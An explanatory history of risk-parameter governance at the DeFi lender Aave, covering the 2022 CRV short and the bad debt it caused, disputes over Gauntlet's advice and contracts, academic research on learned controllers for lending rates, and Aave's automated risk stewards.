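Aave's loss six months later was much smaller, but it came from the settings that Gauntlet was responsible for. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, a trader, took more than $100 million from another protocol, Mango Markets, by inflating the price of his collateral. He then publicly discussed how someone could do something similar on Aave with a token called REN. Within weeks Aave froze REN and a few other tokens, but not CRV, the voting token of the Curve exchange.

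*Short Squeeze in DeFi Lending Market* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023) reports that he deposited about $39 million of USDC on Aave V2 on November 13, then borrowed CRV and sold it over the following days. This is short selling, in which the seller hopes to buy the tokens back at a lower price before returning them. On November 22 he deposited another $24 million, according to *Q4-2022 Risk-Off Measures*, a timeline on Aave's forum. He then borrowed nearly all the remaining CRV and sent 60 million CRV to OKX, a centralized exchange. The price fell to $0.41. Later that day it rose by about 75%, helped by Curve's publication of its stablecoin design.

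The dollar value of a short seller's debt grows as the price rises. At the peak Eisenberg owed about 92 million CRV, according to llamaxyz and Gauntlet (2022), in *[ARC] Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH*, against roughly $63 million of USDC. The liquidation threshold was 89%, so liquidation could begin once the debt reached $56 million, or about $0.61 per CRV. Above about $0.68, the debt exceeded the collateral. CRV went from $0.61 to $0.71 in about an hour. Liquidators repaid 50 million CRV in that hour, but the collateral ran out with 2.65 million CRV still owed, worth $1.6 million to $1.9 million depending on the day. Eisenberg lost about $10 million, and his failed trade quadrupled the bad debt on Aave V2.

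Aave's threshold depended only on the collateral. A threshold of 89% on USDC suits someone who borrows another stablecoin, but it also applied to someone who borrowed a volatile token. Aave V2 had no borrow caps, so one account could borrow all of a token that was available. For CRV, that was more than 15% of the token's total market value. The interest rate was too low to prevent this, since even at full utilization it was 307% a year, or less than 1% a day.

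Gauntlet had been recommending V2's thresholds since 2021. When delegates (people who vote with tokens that other holders assign to them) asked how it had missed the danger, Gauntlet said it used a "security budget" of $100 million. For each token, it estimated how much money an attacker would need to manipulate the price profitably, and it recommended tighter settings if that amount was below the budget. It had agreed on the figure privately with stakeholders, because publishing it would have told attackers how much to raise. Eisenberg spent less than $100 million and lost money, so he did not fit the attacker in Gauntlet's model. One delegate asked whether he had profited from positions elsewhere, which Aave's records could not show.

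Better simulation could have caught this loss. Heimbach and colleagues used public data from November 1 to compare the CRV available to borrow with its market value, and CRV stood out as the easiest target. Gauntlet modeled its stress scenarios on days like March 12, 2020, when the main danger was falling collateral prices. Simulating a jump in the borrowed token's price would have shown that a 12% rise was enough to take a loan from liquidation to loss. On the day of the short, a forum post titled *Discussion: Reducing Long Tail Asset Risk* proposed a maximum liquidation threshold of 80%, which would have widened that margin to 25%.

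Gauntlet and Llama, a contractor that managed Aave's treasury, described the loss as well within projected value at risk (VaR). Gauntlet's *[ARC] Market Downturn* (2022) had put VaR at $8.61 million on November 10. But Eisenberg made his first deposit three days later, so the estimate could not have included his loan, and the smaller loss does not show whether the model was accurate. VaR was also volatile. It had been $37.5 million on November 9, partly because one account had borrowed $70 million during the market crash, and it fell when that account repaid most of the loan.

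Most of the selling happened on one day, but changing a setting by vote took several days. Heimbach and colleagues concluded that a large lending protocol has to choose between offering fewer tokens and trusting a risk manager to act without a vote. They thought the second option compromised decentralization. Aave V3 already allowed the DAO to appoint such a manager.

### The Curve founder's loan

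Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, was the largest depositor of CRV on Aave, where he used it as collateral for stablecoin loans. In November 2022 he had 174 million CRV there, 27% of the circulating supply. Some people thought Eisenberg was trying to push CRV low enough to force the sale of Egorov's collateral. Heimbach and colleagues doubted it, because the loan's health factor was around 1.5 and Egorov could add collateral. By June 2023 Egorov had 288 million CRV on Aave, against a debt of about $63 million in USDT, another dollar stablecoin.

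In June 2023, Gauntlet proposed that Aave V2 freeze CRV, which would block new deposits and new borrowing of the token, and set its loan-to-value limit to zero (Lei, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *Risk Parameter Updates for AAVE V2 Ethereum*). A loan backed by CRV looked safe on the usual measure, since CRV would have to fall 40% before liquidation began and 70% before the debt exceeded the collateral. But Gauntlet (2023) estimated that the market could absorb only about $6 million of liquidations while the price was falling.

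The argument for a freeze concerned how Egorov would respond if CRV's price fell. A 16% fall would lower his health factor from 1.6 to 1.4, and he could restore it by repaying 7.7 million USDT or by depositing another 41 million CRV. Depositing CRV would leave a larger loan than repaying would, and more CRV for liquidators to sell. Gauntlet calculated that if CRV then collapsed, the bad debt would be about 19% higher than if he had repaid. A freeze would stop him from depositing more CRV, so he would have to repay or deposit other collateral.

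Opponents called a freeze too extreme. It would also have stopped a borrower in trouble from using the collateral he had most of. Chaos Labs, Aave's second risk firm, recommended small, regular cuts to the threshold instead. Chaos Labs (2023) proposed lowering it from 58% to 55% and calculated that this would liquidate two accounts holding about $3 in total. Token holders approved the cut by 419,450 votes to 27. Gauntlet's proposal received no votes in favor and 423,700 against.

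Gauntlet put the zero limit to another vote in July, as part of a wider package of changes, and lost again. According to DL News, Marc Zeller, an influential delegate, accused the firm of trying to "sneak it back in". Gauntlet's chief executive, Tarun Chitra, replied that it made sense to test opinion while there was no emergency.

At the end of that month, hackers drained several Curve pools, including the main one for trading CRV on Ethereum. CRV fell from $0.73 to $0.50 in two days, according to Blockworks' *Curve’s Egorov turns to notable counterparties to bail out his DeFi positions*. Egorov owed more than $110 million across several protocols, and some of his loans would be liquidated if CRV fell to about $0.35. Aave's voters now approved measures they had earlier rejected. The zero limit passed with more than 900,000 votes, according to *Blameless Post Mortem* (2023), a record of every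 CRV proposal. *Gauntlet Recommendation to Freeze CRV on Aave v2 Ethereum* (Lei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the earlier reasons for a freeze, and the freeze passed by 818,837 votes to zero. Gauntlet and Chaos Labs also agreed to recommend threshold cuts jointly every two weeks.

Egorov raised cash by selling 106 million CRV for $46 million, about $0.43 each, according to The Block's *Curve Finance founder gets liquidated amid sharp drop in CRV token price*. Aave's DAO bought 5 million CRV with $2 million from its treasury. In late September he repaid the last of his Aave debt with money borrowed on another protocol, Silo, according to The Block's *Curve founder Michael Egorov settles Aave debt*. He still owed $42.7 million on four other protocols. In June 2024 CRV fell again, and liquidators sold most of the collateral behind his loans. The Defiant's *Curve Finance founder Michael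 Egorov suffers massive liquidations* quotes him as saying that his positions were "too large for markets to handle" and had caused $10 million of bad debt on Curve's own lending protocol. He said he had repaid 93% of it.

Aave lost nothing on the loan, which favors the gradual approach. But it avoided a loss partly because CRV stopped falling at $0.50 and private buyers were willing to take 106 million tokens. The liquidations of June 2024 support Gauntlet's view that the market could not absorb a position of this size. Still, an earlier freeze would not necessarily have been better, since it could have pushed the borrower to sell CRV sooner. Gauntlet also wanted to "absolutely minimize" bad debt, an aim many of the voters did not share. During the 2022 contract debate, one delegate had argued that Aave should weigh bad debt against the interest and fees it earned.

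### Fees, refunds and a second firm

Aave renewed Gauntlet's contract in 2021 with no votes against. The next renewal came up for a vote on November 16, 2022, six days before the CRV loss. The fee still followed the 2021 formula but came to about half as much because borrowing on Aave had fallen, as Boardroom's *Gauntlet Proposes Extending their Risk Management Work at Aave* noted. The proposal failed in a vote with record turnout, and Gauntlet then proposed a lower price.

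| Vote | Annual fee | Held back for refunds | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $2.57 million | $772,417 | Failed |
| December 2022 | $2 million | $600,000 | 77% |
| December 2023 | $1.6 million | $480,000 | 61% |

Ernesto Boado, formerly Aave's chief technology officer, was among those who voted no in November. He argued that a firm running continuous simulations should have noticed that the USDC threshold was risky, and that Gauntlet had reacted too slowly before the loss and too drastically after it. He did not object to the price. Another delegate admitted to lacking the tools and time to check Gauntlet's calculations, and asked it to publish its assumptions so that token holders could debate those instead. Gauntlet listed several of its own mistakes, including advice on the stablecoin FEI that had led to forced liquidations.

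Gauntlet's contract made it pay for failed advice only through a refund. Gauntlet put 30% of its fee into a vault and promised to return some of it if its settings led to bad debt. After the CRV loss, Gauntlet gave up the money set aside under its previous contract, about $308,000 of staked AAVE tokens. This was about a sixth of the $1.88 million needed to cover the loss, and the treasury was to pay the rest. One forum member objected to paying anything, because Egorov had supplied 86% of the CRV in the pool and could afford the loss.

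A refund of this size gives a firm little reason to worry about a very large loss. The contract that Gauntlet (2022) won that December put $600,000 at stake. If a tenth of Egorov's $63 million debt had gone bad, the refund would have covered less than 10% of the loss. Gauntlet would have owed nothing more for losses above $600,000, though they would have hurt its reputation and perhaps lost it the next contract.

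The DAO had hired Chaos Labs in the same month as the CRV loss, and several delegates wanted two competing firms. The firms disagreed almost immediately. Gauntlet's emergency proposal to freeze 17 tokens took effect on November 27, and three days later a proposal from Chaos Labs and Llama reversed part of the freeze, which Llama considered too conservative.

With a second opinion, voters who could not check the mathematics could see where the experts differed and pick the advice they preferred. In the CRV dispute, they chose the milder option every time until Curve was hacked. The joint recommendations after August 2023 removed that choice and much of the competition.

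### Gauntlet leaves Aave

On February 21, 2024, ten weeks after Aave last renewed Gauntlet's contract (Gauntlet, 2023), co-founder John Morrow announced on Aave's forum that the firm was quitting and would end its payments from Aave as soon as possible. He said the firm had found it difficult to navigate the "inconsistent guidelines and unwritten objectives of the ..."

For example, he said Aave users had criticized Gauntlet for asking for help with a plan to give them ARB tokens, but days later overwhelmingly backed a similar plan for another token. Unchained (2024) reported two more examples. Other contributors had made duplicate proposals while Aave was removing the stablecoin TUSD, and Gauntlet had faced a backlash over an audit of bad debt that built up after Aave paused some V2 markets for security reasons. DL News also reported that in December 2023 Gauntlet advised waiting until Aave's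 own stablecoin, GHO, was back at a dollar before letting holders exchange it for other stablecoins, but token holders voted to go ahead immediately.

Zeller replied that the complaint about unfair treatment was a "poor excuse" for pursuing more profitable work elsewhere, and that Gauntlet did not want to look mercenary. He had previously called Gauntlet Aave's slowest service provider. The Block's *Gauntlet announces exit from Aave as risk manager* (2024) reports that Boado was disappointed that Gauntlet had broken the DAO's trust partway through a contract. Paul Frambot, co-founder of the rival lending protocol Morpho, considered the exit inevitable. He said DAOs gave risk consultants badly aligned incentives and uncertain income, and mixed politics with complex mathematics.

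Both accounts could be true. Gauntlet soon began working with Morpho, where it became a curator, a firm that runs lending vaults for a fee. This fits Zeller's charge, but a firm tired of asking for votes might also make this move, because a curator sets a vault's limits itself.

The episode is a fair test of whether a risk adviser can be independent when token holders, who gain from the protocol's growth, decide every year whether to keep it. Gauntlet did give unwelcome advice. It proposed freezing CRV knowing that reactions on the forum were mixed, and proposed it again after a vote in which nobody supported the freeze. It also recommended restricting tokens while its fee depended on the number of active tokens and the amount borrowed. Gauntlet estimated that the restrictions of November 2022 cut the price of its next contract by at least $300,000. Aave removed this penalty that December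 by adopting a flat fee.

Support for Gauntlet still fell from unanimous in 2021 to 61% in 2023. Its caution was one reason, but Boado and others also blamed it for being too lax before the CRV loss. Token holders also cared about risk, because their treasury and insurance fund paid for bad debt. But interest and fees came in every day while large losses were rare, and an adviser who warned of a loss that didn't happen had little evidence of its value at the next renewal. Under its annual contract, Gauntlet could say what it thought but could not act on its own advice, and the voters who had overruled it had a say in whether to renew the contract.

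## 2023 to 2026: Research on learned controllers for lending settings

At Aave, Gauntlet could recommend settings but needed a vote to change them. In the same years, academic researchers were testing controllers, software that would monitor a lending market and adjust its settings without a new proposal each time. None of these controllers is a language model, unlike the agents that some vault managers adopted in 2026.

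The researchers treat parameter setting as a control problem. At regular intervals, a controller reads the state of the market, such as token prices, utilization, deposits, debt and competitors' rates. It then takes an action, such as raising a collateral factor or lowering a borrowing rate, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In reinforcement learning, a program uses simulated or recorded experience to learn a rule, called a policy, for choosing the action in each state that leads to the highest total reward. Unlike a risk firm's simulation, which produces one set of numbers that stays in place until the next change, a policy also specifies how to respond when the market moves.

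### What the reward counts

Someone has to choose the controller's reward, and an obvious choice is the protocol's income. Suppose borrowers have locked up $100 million of collateral, always borrow up to the limit and pay 5% annual interest, of which the protocol keeps a tenth. The protocol earns $375,000 a year at a limit of 75% and $425,000 at 85%, so a controller rewarded for income will choose 85%.

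Now suppose a severe crash comes once in ten years on average, and the looser limit adds $2 million to the bad debt from each crash. The average cost is $200,000 a year, four times the extra income. Subtracting bad debt from the reward fixes the problem only if the controller's training includes such crashes about as often as they happen. There is about a two-in-three chance that four years of data would contain no such crash, and the controller would then again learn that 85% is better.

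Chainrisk's formula kept value at risk as a separate limit that profit could not override. A learned controller's reward usually adds gains and losses into one number, so enough income can outweigh a risk that token holders would have refused.

### Auto.gov

Xu and colleagues presented Auto.gov as the first attempt to apply artificial intelligence to the governance of decentralized finance. Its agent can raise, lower or keep the collateral factor of each token in a simulated market modeled on Aave. The agent's reward is the change in the protocol's net position (reserves minus bad debt), compared with an identical market where every collateral factor stays at 80%. Xu and colleagues based the reward on profit because token holders own the protocol. Borrowers' losses in liquidations don't count directly.

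The market has three tokens: ether, USDC and an invented volatile token, TKN. One simulated user represents all depositors and borrowers. The user moves money in or out depending on how the protocol's terms compare with fixed outside rates, and borrows more cautiously after a liquidation. Any change to a collateral factor also makes the user hold back funds, because the change makes the protocol look unstable.

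The agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. It starts training by acting at random and gradually relies more on its estimates. Training took 7,301 simulated episodes, or about four hours on a laptop. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward loses half its weight for each day it is delayed. Xu and colleagues describe this as weighing immediate and long-term results equally, and the weights on all future days do add up to the weight on today. But a loss ten days away counts for about a thousandth of its size, so 0.5 is a strange choice for valuing the risk that bad loans build up slowly.

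In some training runs, an attacker multiplied the reported price of TKN by 200 on three random days per episode, deposited TKN and borrowed as much ether and USDC as possible. A collateral factor is a poor defense against this attack, which stays profitable at any factor above 0.5%. At 80%, one TKN would support loans worth 160 TKN at the true price. A supply cap or a better price oracle would limit the damage more directly, as at Venus, but the agent could change only collateral factors.

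Even so, the trained agent's net position ended more than 60% above the baseline with attacks and about 10% above it without them. Each percentage comes from a single episode that Xu and colleagues chose because its score was in the top quarter of episodes where the agent beat the baseline, so neither represents typical performance. Bankruptcies also became much rarer during training. The agent kept collateral factors consistently high when there were no attacks and was less aggressive when there were. Training taught it to be careful about these attacks but would not have taught it to be careful about other dangers.

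Xu and colleagues then ran the trained agent on real daily prices of USDC and LINK, the token of the oracle provider Chainlink. It earned ten times as much as the fixed 80% setting and 14% more than the better of two other automatic methods. That method was a weekly rule:

collateral factor = 75% − 0.08 × volatility

where volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes over the past week. At a volatility of 5%, the rule gives 74.6%, so in practice it is close to a constant 75%. It must nevertheless have earned almost nine times as much as the constant 80%. Such a large difference from such a small change probably says more about how the simulated user reacts than about lending. Most of the reported gain over the baseline did not require a neural network.

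In this test, the agent changed collateral factors in the first few steps and then barely changed them again. This is the right behavior to learn when the user dislikes every change. The test therefore supports choosing better starting values, but provides little evidence on whether continuous adjustment would help.

Xu and colleagues also limited each change to 2.5%, so that people would have time to notice and correct a bad decision. At one step a day, the agent could still raise a collateral factor from 80% to 95% in six or seven days, while an ordinary Aave vote takes thirteen. A step limit therefore needs a total limit, or someone with the power to stop the controller. Xu and colleagues also warn that whoever trains the agent could bias it for private profit, and that an attacker who works out its policy could predict its next move.

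### Learning from Aave's own history

*From Rules to Rewards* (Qu, Gogol and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulated user with daily data on Aave's ether and bitcoin pools from March 2021 to February 2025. Its controller changes the rates that borrowers pay and depositors earn. The reward penalizes utilization far from its target, large changes in rates, and expensive borrowing, and it gives credit for higher deposit rates. A single weight sets the balance between borrowers and depositors.

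On Aave, the deposit rate is the borrowing rate times utilization, less the protocol's share. With utilization at 80% and a protocol share of 15%, depositors earn 68% of the borrowing rate. A reward that weights a point of deposit interest the same as a point of borrowing cost therefore favors lower rates, while one that gives deposit interest twice the weight favors higher rates. Qu and colleagues adjusted the weights during training, so that tuning partly determined what the controller treated as a fair rate.

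Learning from records has a particular difficulty. The program may overrate an action that nobody ever took, because no record shows it failing. Qu and colleagues compared three ways to handle this:

- Behavior cloning simply copies what Aave's rates did in similar conditions.
- Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated reward of actions that are missing from the records.
- TD3-BC looks for actions with a high estimated reward but adds a penalty for straying from the recorded ones.

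The researchers judged TD3-BC the best. Behavior cloning could not improve on past rate decisions, and conservative Q-learning trained erratically. They based this ranking mainly on how smoothly each method's errors shrank during training. Shrinking errors show that the program's estimates became consistent with each other and with the records, but not that its rates would have worked better.

TD3-BC's rates stayed close to Aave's. Over the full period, the volatility of its rate changes was only 0.45% to 1.57% higher. The largest difference was in the bitcoin pool's deposit rate between April and October 2024, when volatility was 84% higher. Even then, the typical change was small, at about 0.010 percentage points compared with about 0.005 for Aave.

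Qu and colleagues also looked at three stressful episodes. When USDC lost its dollar peg in March 2023, Aave's rates barely moved, while TD3-BC briefly raised the deposit rate. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, TD3-BC raised the borrowing rate sooner than Aave did. In the ether crash of August 2024, it offered depositors more than Aave did. They take these results as a sign that the method can generalize to crises, but all three episodes were in the training data. A fairer test would be to train the controller on data up to, say, the end of 2022 and then run it through March 2023.

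A deeper problem with the comparison is that the borrowers in the records were responding to Aave's actual rates. If TD3-BC had charged more in November 2022, some of them might have repaid, changing utilization by an amount that cannot be determined from the records. The higher deposit rates are also hypothetical, since borrowers would have had to pay for them. Although Qu and colleagues discuss better control of bad debt, their reward has no term for it. They acknowledge that the policy has no hard safety limits and could be risky in conditions absent from its training data.

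### Estimating the rate that borrowers will accept

A group led by Mahsa Bastankhah at Princeton designed controllers that don't use neural networks. A program estimates how borrowers and lenders respond to interest rates, then calculates the rate to set. The fixed curve changes the rate only after enough people have borrowed or repaid to shift utilization.

*Thinking Fast and Slow* (Bastankhah, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two controllers, and the fast one sets the interest rate. If total debt shrinks by 1% in a period when the rate is 6% and grows by 1% when it is 4%, a straight line through those two points crosses zero at 5%, the rate at which borrowing would hold steady. With many noisy observations, the controller fits the line by least squares. It also occasionally tries a random rate, because repeating the same rate would give no new information about the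 slope.

The slow controller sets the collateral factor. It estimates the token's volatility and the rates available elsewhere, then tries about a hundred possible factors and picks the one that best keeps utilization near its target, with a penalty for expected defaults. In one simulated run, the controller cut the factor from 95% to 84%, and utilization settled at the target of 50%. After volatility changed at step 3,000, the controller took about 200 steps to detect the change and then cut the factor to 64%.

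The planner worked as designed in that run, but the run appears to have set the weight on defaults to zero, so it tested only utilization control. A real protocol also could not safely make the second cut if the liquidation threshold moved with it. For this reason, Aave's voters had lowered the threshold on the Curve founder's loan by about three points at a time.

A second design, *AgileRate* (Bastankhah, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024), models both sides of the market. It assumes that, within a normal range of rates, borrowing falls in a straight line as the rate rises and deposits increase in a straight line as depositors earn more. The controller re-estimates both lines at every step, giving more weight to recent data, and sets the rate at which the two lines produce the target utilization. In the paper's setup, each observation counts 85% as much as the one after it and steps are three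 hours long, so data from 30 hours earlier has about a fifth of the weight of the latest.

They compared this with Compound's fixed curve, using behavior estimated from Compound's pools between February 2024 and February 2025 and a utilization target of 80%. Converting their squared errors into percentage points gives the typical distance from the target:

| Pool | AgileRate | Compound's curve |
|---|---|---|
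| DAI | 9.2 points | 11.9 points |
| USDC | 3.0 points | 8.9 points |
| USDT | 1.0 point | 5.7 points |

The improvement is large for two of the three pools, but the simulated users followed the same linear model that the controller assumes. The evidence for that model is its average error of 1% to 2.1% when predicting borrowing and deposits one three-hour step ahead. Totals in a large pool usually change little in three hours, so a forecast of no change might be nearly as accurate.

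The data also shows that DAI was harder because its borrowers responded more slowly to rate changes. USDC and USDT users responded within about three hours, but the best fit for DAI borrowers had a delay of 78 hours. A controller designed for a quick response could keep raising the rate for three days before the first increase took effect.

### The liquidation threshold and expected default

Both designs include a formula for how much lenders should expect to lose on a loan. The expected loss per dollar of debt is the average amount by which the collateral falls short of that dollar after one step, counting steps with no shortfall as zero. It depends on the ratio of debt to collateral value, the collateral's volatility, and its average price drift. AgileRate sets the ratio to the liquidation threshold, because liquidators are supposed to bring every loan back to the threshold before the next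 step. Lenders then lose money only if the collateral's value falls from its level at the threshold to below the debt in a single step.

For a step with 10% volatility and no drift, the expected loss is at most about 0.72% of the debt with a 90% threshold and about 0.04% with an 80% threshold. On $100 million of debt, all of it at the threshold, that is roughly $720,000 compared with $43,000. Halving volatility to 5% has a similar effect, reducing the expected loss with a 90% threshold to about 0.03%.

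This gives a protocol a way to tie its threshold to volatility that anyone can check. Its weak point is the length of a step, which Bastankhah and colleagues set to one block. That assumes liquidators respond within seconds, but on March 12, 2020 some could not act for hours. The volatility in the formula should cover the whole time that liquidators cannot act. The formula also ignores the liquidation bonus, which makes losses begin earlier.

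The formula also assumes normally distributed price changes. With a daily volatility of 10%, a 43% fall like that day's should happen less than once in 200,000 years. A protocol that relied on the formula would need to set volatility much higher than its recent level, and someone would have to choose how much higher.

AgileRate also includes a controller for the gap between the collateral factor and the liquidation threshold. It keeps the threshold at 90% and lowers the collateral factor when ether becomes more volatile, aiming for average liquidations of 1% or 0.1%. Borrowers already at the old limit get extra protection only if they add collateral. Bastankhah and colleagues report that users who had added collateral shortly before being liquidated accounted for $53 million of the $116 million liquidated in Aave's ether market in the first six days of August 2024. They estimate that 15%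 more collateral would have nearly halved the number of liquidations among these users.

### Borrowers who adapt

Borrowers can manipulate a controller that learns from their behavior. Suppose borrowers would take $100 million at a rate of zero and $5 million less for each percentage point. A borrower who accounts for 20% of that demand holds back, pretending to accept only a very low rate. The controller underestimates demand and lowers the rate for everyone, and the large borrower then takes the loan. In AgileRate's formula, the largest effect on the rate is the borrower's share of demand divided by twice the sensitivity of the other borrowers' demand to the rate, here $20 million / (2 × $5 million), or 2 percentage points.

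If the other borrowers were half as sensitive, the effect could reach 4 points, and if they weren't sensitive at all, it would have no limit. Large users can also manipulate a fixed curve by holding back deposits or loans to move utilization, but the rate always stays within the curve's range, which is an advantage of the older method.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested a defense that gives less weight to observations far from the model's predictions. Against a simulated borrower who exaggerated demand for 100 steps at a time, the ordinary controller's rate was off by up to 3.13 times the right rate. With the defense, the error stayed below 0.5 times the right rate. But a real crisis also produces observations far from the predictions, so the controller may respond slowly when speed matters most. Their attack tests don't measure this effect.

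*Thinking Fast and Slow* assumes that no single user is large enough to matter, and Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold on many platforms. The Curve founder's loan is one exception. They also note that the people who order transactions on a blockchain could run the controller's calculation in advance and choose the order that benefits them.

Users are already studying how to optimize against the existing rules. *Leveraged positions on decentralized lending platforms* (2026) takes the protocols' interest-rate models as given and calculates how a user should divide money among the protocols, allowing for position size and transaction costs. A learned controller would be a new rule to optimize against. Xu and colleagues suggest also training the simulated users to look for ways to profit from the agent's decisions, but Auto.gov's simulated user follows a fixed script.

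### From simulation to a live market

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists papers on setting lending rates with control theory and deep learning, and one by Gauntlet's Tarun Chitra on minimizing regret, the gap between a method's results and those of the best choice in hindsight. In a talk at the Ethereum conference EthCC on March 31, 2026, Krzysztof Gogol, a co-author of the Aave study, proposed a reinforcement-learning control layer that adjusts both rates and risk settings. The abstract of *AI as a Curator Layer for DeFi Lending* (Gogol, 2026) mentions stress scenarios but no live trial. Xu, Qu, Bastankhah and their colleagues don't report one either. Aave did put an automatic interest-rate controller into operation, and it came under strain in February 2026.

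A live trial would show how real users respond to the controller, which simulations and past records leave open. It would also put depositors' money at risk and make borrowers pay the experimental rates. Bastankhah and colleagues' simulated controller sometimes tried random rates between 1 and 20, presumably percent. At 20%, a borrower with a tenfold staked-ether loop would lose about 0.4% of their own money per day. Most such borrowers would leave before seeing whether the rate fell, which would change the demand the controller was trying to measure.

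## 2023 to 2025: Automatic updates within limits set by vote

While the learned controllers stayed in simulation, Aave was already letting software change live settings under much simpler rules. The main reason was workload. By late 2024 Aave ran on more than ten networks, and Omer Goldberg, chief executive of Chaos Labs, told Unchained that it had thousands of parameters to manage. Changing one required four teams to write the code, make a proposal, deploy the contract and collect signatures, which took 96 hours on average. That figure fits only Aave's shorter process for simple changes, and in 2023 one forum member had put the real duration closer to ten days than five.

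Voters were tired too. A delegate estimated in 2023 that about 80% of recent Aave votes concerned risk settings, and most of these were routine.

### Caps first

In *BGD. Risk Steward Phase 1*, BGD Labs, a development firm that Aave paid, proposed a smart contract called a Risk Steward that can change certain settings without a vote on each change. Its code limits how far and how often those settings can move. A risk firm operates the steward within those limits, and token holders can withdraw the steward's permission by vote.

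The first steward, which Aave activated in 2023, could only raise supply and borrow caps, once every five days for each token. Gauntlet and Chaos Labs both had to sign each change. BGD Labs suggested a maximum increase of 50%. Chaos Labs wanted 100%, because new tokens often start with small caps that fill quickly, and Aave adopted the higher limit. The cap for cbETH, a liquid staking token, had recently filled within hours, and doubling it from 30,000 to 60,000 through governance took ten days. Two steward updates would have raised it to 67,500 in the same time, even with a 50% limit.

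BGD Labs left out cap cuts because a large cut can in effect freeze a market. It was too optimistic in considering increases harmless, because doubling a cap twice within ten days can let in more collateral than liquidators could sell. Requiring two signatures was the better safeguard. BGD Labs later wrote that the two firms sometimes disagreed about a cap, and then either put the question to a vote or did nothing.

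### Beyond caps

After Gauntlet left in 2024, Aave replaced this steward with a generalized version that could also change interest-rate curves, LTVs, liquidation thresholds and bonuses. Token holders approved it in November 2024. *[AAVE] Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* gave three reasons for the change: two independent risk firms advised the DAO, votes on small risk changes had been unanimous, and a contract could enforce the limits.

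The new steward still needed two signatures, but now from Chaos Labs and BGD Labs. BGD Labs checked that each transaction was correct and had no say in the recommendation. LlamaRisk, by then Aave's second risk firm, was not a signer. So when Aave widened the steward's powers, it also dropped the requirement that two risk firms agree.

Some limits are relative and others absolute. A relative limit of 100% lets a cap double, while an absolute limit of 0.25 points lets an LTV of 75% move to 75.25% at most. To save time, the delegate group ACI, led by Marc Zeller, proposed wider limits in *[ARFC] Risk Steward Parameter Updates Phase 3* (2025), and token holders approved them in March 2025. The largest allowed change rose from 5 points to 20 for slope2, from 0.5 to 1 for slope1 and the base rate, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for LTVs and liquidation thresholds. ACI had first proposed larger increases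 for the collateral settings but reduced them two days before the vote.

The steward could still change liquidation thresholds only slowly. A cut of three points, the size voters had approved for the Curve founder's loan, would take six updates over fifteen days, about as long as a vote. The slow pace is sensible because a threshold cut can liquidate existing loans.

### The first automatic setting

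In November 2024 token holders had also approved automatic updates to the interest rate on WETH (ether in token form) in a separate Aave market for Lido's staked ether. Borrowers in this market, which Aave later named Prime, mostly looped wstETH, meaning they borrowed WETH against it to buy more. Looping is profitable only while borrowing WETH costs less than staking earns.

Once a day, Chaos Labs' software read Lido's staking yield, subtracted 0.5 percentage points and recommended the result as slope1, with no need for simulation. If staking pays 3%, slope1 is 2.5%, and with utilization at the kink a tenfold loop earns 7.5% a year. If the staking yield then drops to 2.7%, the loop earns 4.5% if slope1 stays at 2.5%, and 7.2% if the rule lowers it to 2.2%.

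The steward allowed slope1 to move by up to 0.5 points a day, but Chaos Labs could adjust the rule within that limit. In the discussion under BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation*, a forum member later asked the firm to reintroduce the discount to Lido's yield, which it had evidently dropped. They also reported that rate updates on February 3 and 5, 2025 had coincided with a loss at Instadapp Lite, a product that runs leveraged staking positions. The small rate changes were enough to make Instadapp Lite move some of its ether debt from Prime to Aave's main market and to Spark.

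### One update from start to finish

Caps came next. In the four months from October 1, 2024, Chaos Labs made 178 cap changes by hand. For each one, staff noticed that a cap might need changing, ran a simulation, wrote a forum post, prepared the transaction and asked BGD Labs for its signature. Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation*, approved in February 2025, automated all of this for fifteen tokens on the Arbitrum network. For a token with a supply cap of 10,000, an increase would work as follows:

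1. Software in Chaos Labs' cloud monitors how much of the cap is in use. If the median stays above a set level for a full day, the software starts a simulation.
2. The simulation stress-tests larger caps against users' current positions, the liquidity available on that network and the token's circulating supply. Suppose the result is 12,500.
3. The software publishes 12,500 to a contract on the blockchain, the risk oracle. At this point the market's cap is still 10,000.
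4. A bot, normally on Chainlink's automation service, passes the number on to Aave's steward. Anyone else may do this too, because the checks are the same whoever sends it.
5. Aave's contracts check that the token is on the approved list, that at least three days have passed since the last change, and that the new cap is within 30% of the old one, here between 7,000 and 13,000.
6. The number passes, and the steward sets the cap to 12,500 in the live market.

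The last steps take less than a minute, according to Goldberg. A recommendation of 15,000 would fail the fifth step and leave the cap at 10,000. Chaos Labs' method halves a cap that has been mostly unused for a month, but the same limit means that cutting it from 10,000 to 5,000 takes two updates three days apart, the first of which lowers it to 7,000.

The fifth step compares the new number only with the old one, so a mistake of less than 30% goes through, whether it comes from bad data in the simulation or from a change in the market since the simulation ran. Chaos Labs kept some speculative tokens, such as ezETH on Arbitrum, out of the system and continued to set their caps by hand.

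Aave extended the system to Base and Avalanche after 55 updates on Arbitrum, then to Optimism, BNB, Gnosis and Polygon in August 2025. It kept manual caps in its largest market, the main one on Ethereum.

### How far a setting can move in a week

*AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* lists the automatic limits in force at the end of 2025. The table compares some of them with the manual limits and shows the largest change over seven days if every update used its full allowance.

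| Setting | Updated | Largest step | Minimum wait | Largest move in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and borrow caps, seven networks | Automatically | 30% of current value | 3 days | 2.2 times the starting cap |
| Slope2, main Ethereum market and Linea | Automatically | 4 points | 8 hours | 84 points |
| Slope1 for WETH, Prime | Automatically | 0.5 points | 1 day | 3.5 points |
| Supply and borrow caps | By hand | 100% of current value | 3 days | 8 times the starting cap |
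| Slope2 | By hand | 20 points | 3 days | 60 points |
| Liquidation threshold | By hand | 0.5 points | 3 days | 1.5 points |

Slope2 could move the furthest. In a USDC market with a kink of 94%, a slope1 of 4.10% and a slope2 of 10%, borrowers pay 9.1% a year at 97% utilization. After 21 consecutive increases of 4 points, slope2 would be 94% and borrowers would pay 51.1% at the same utilization.

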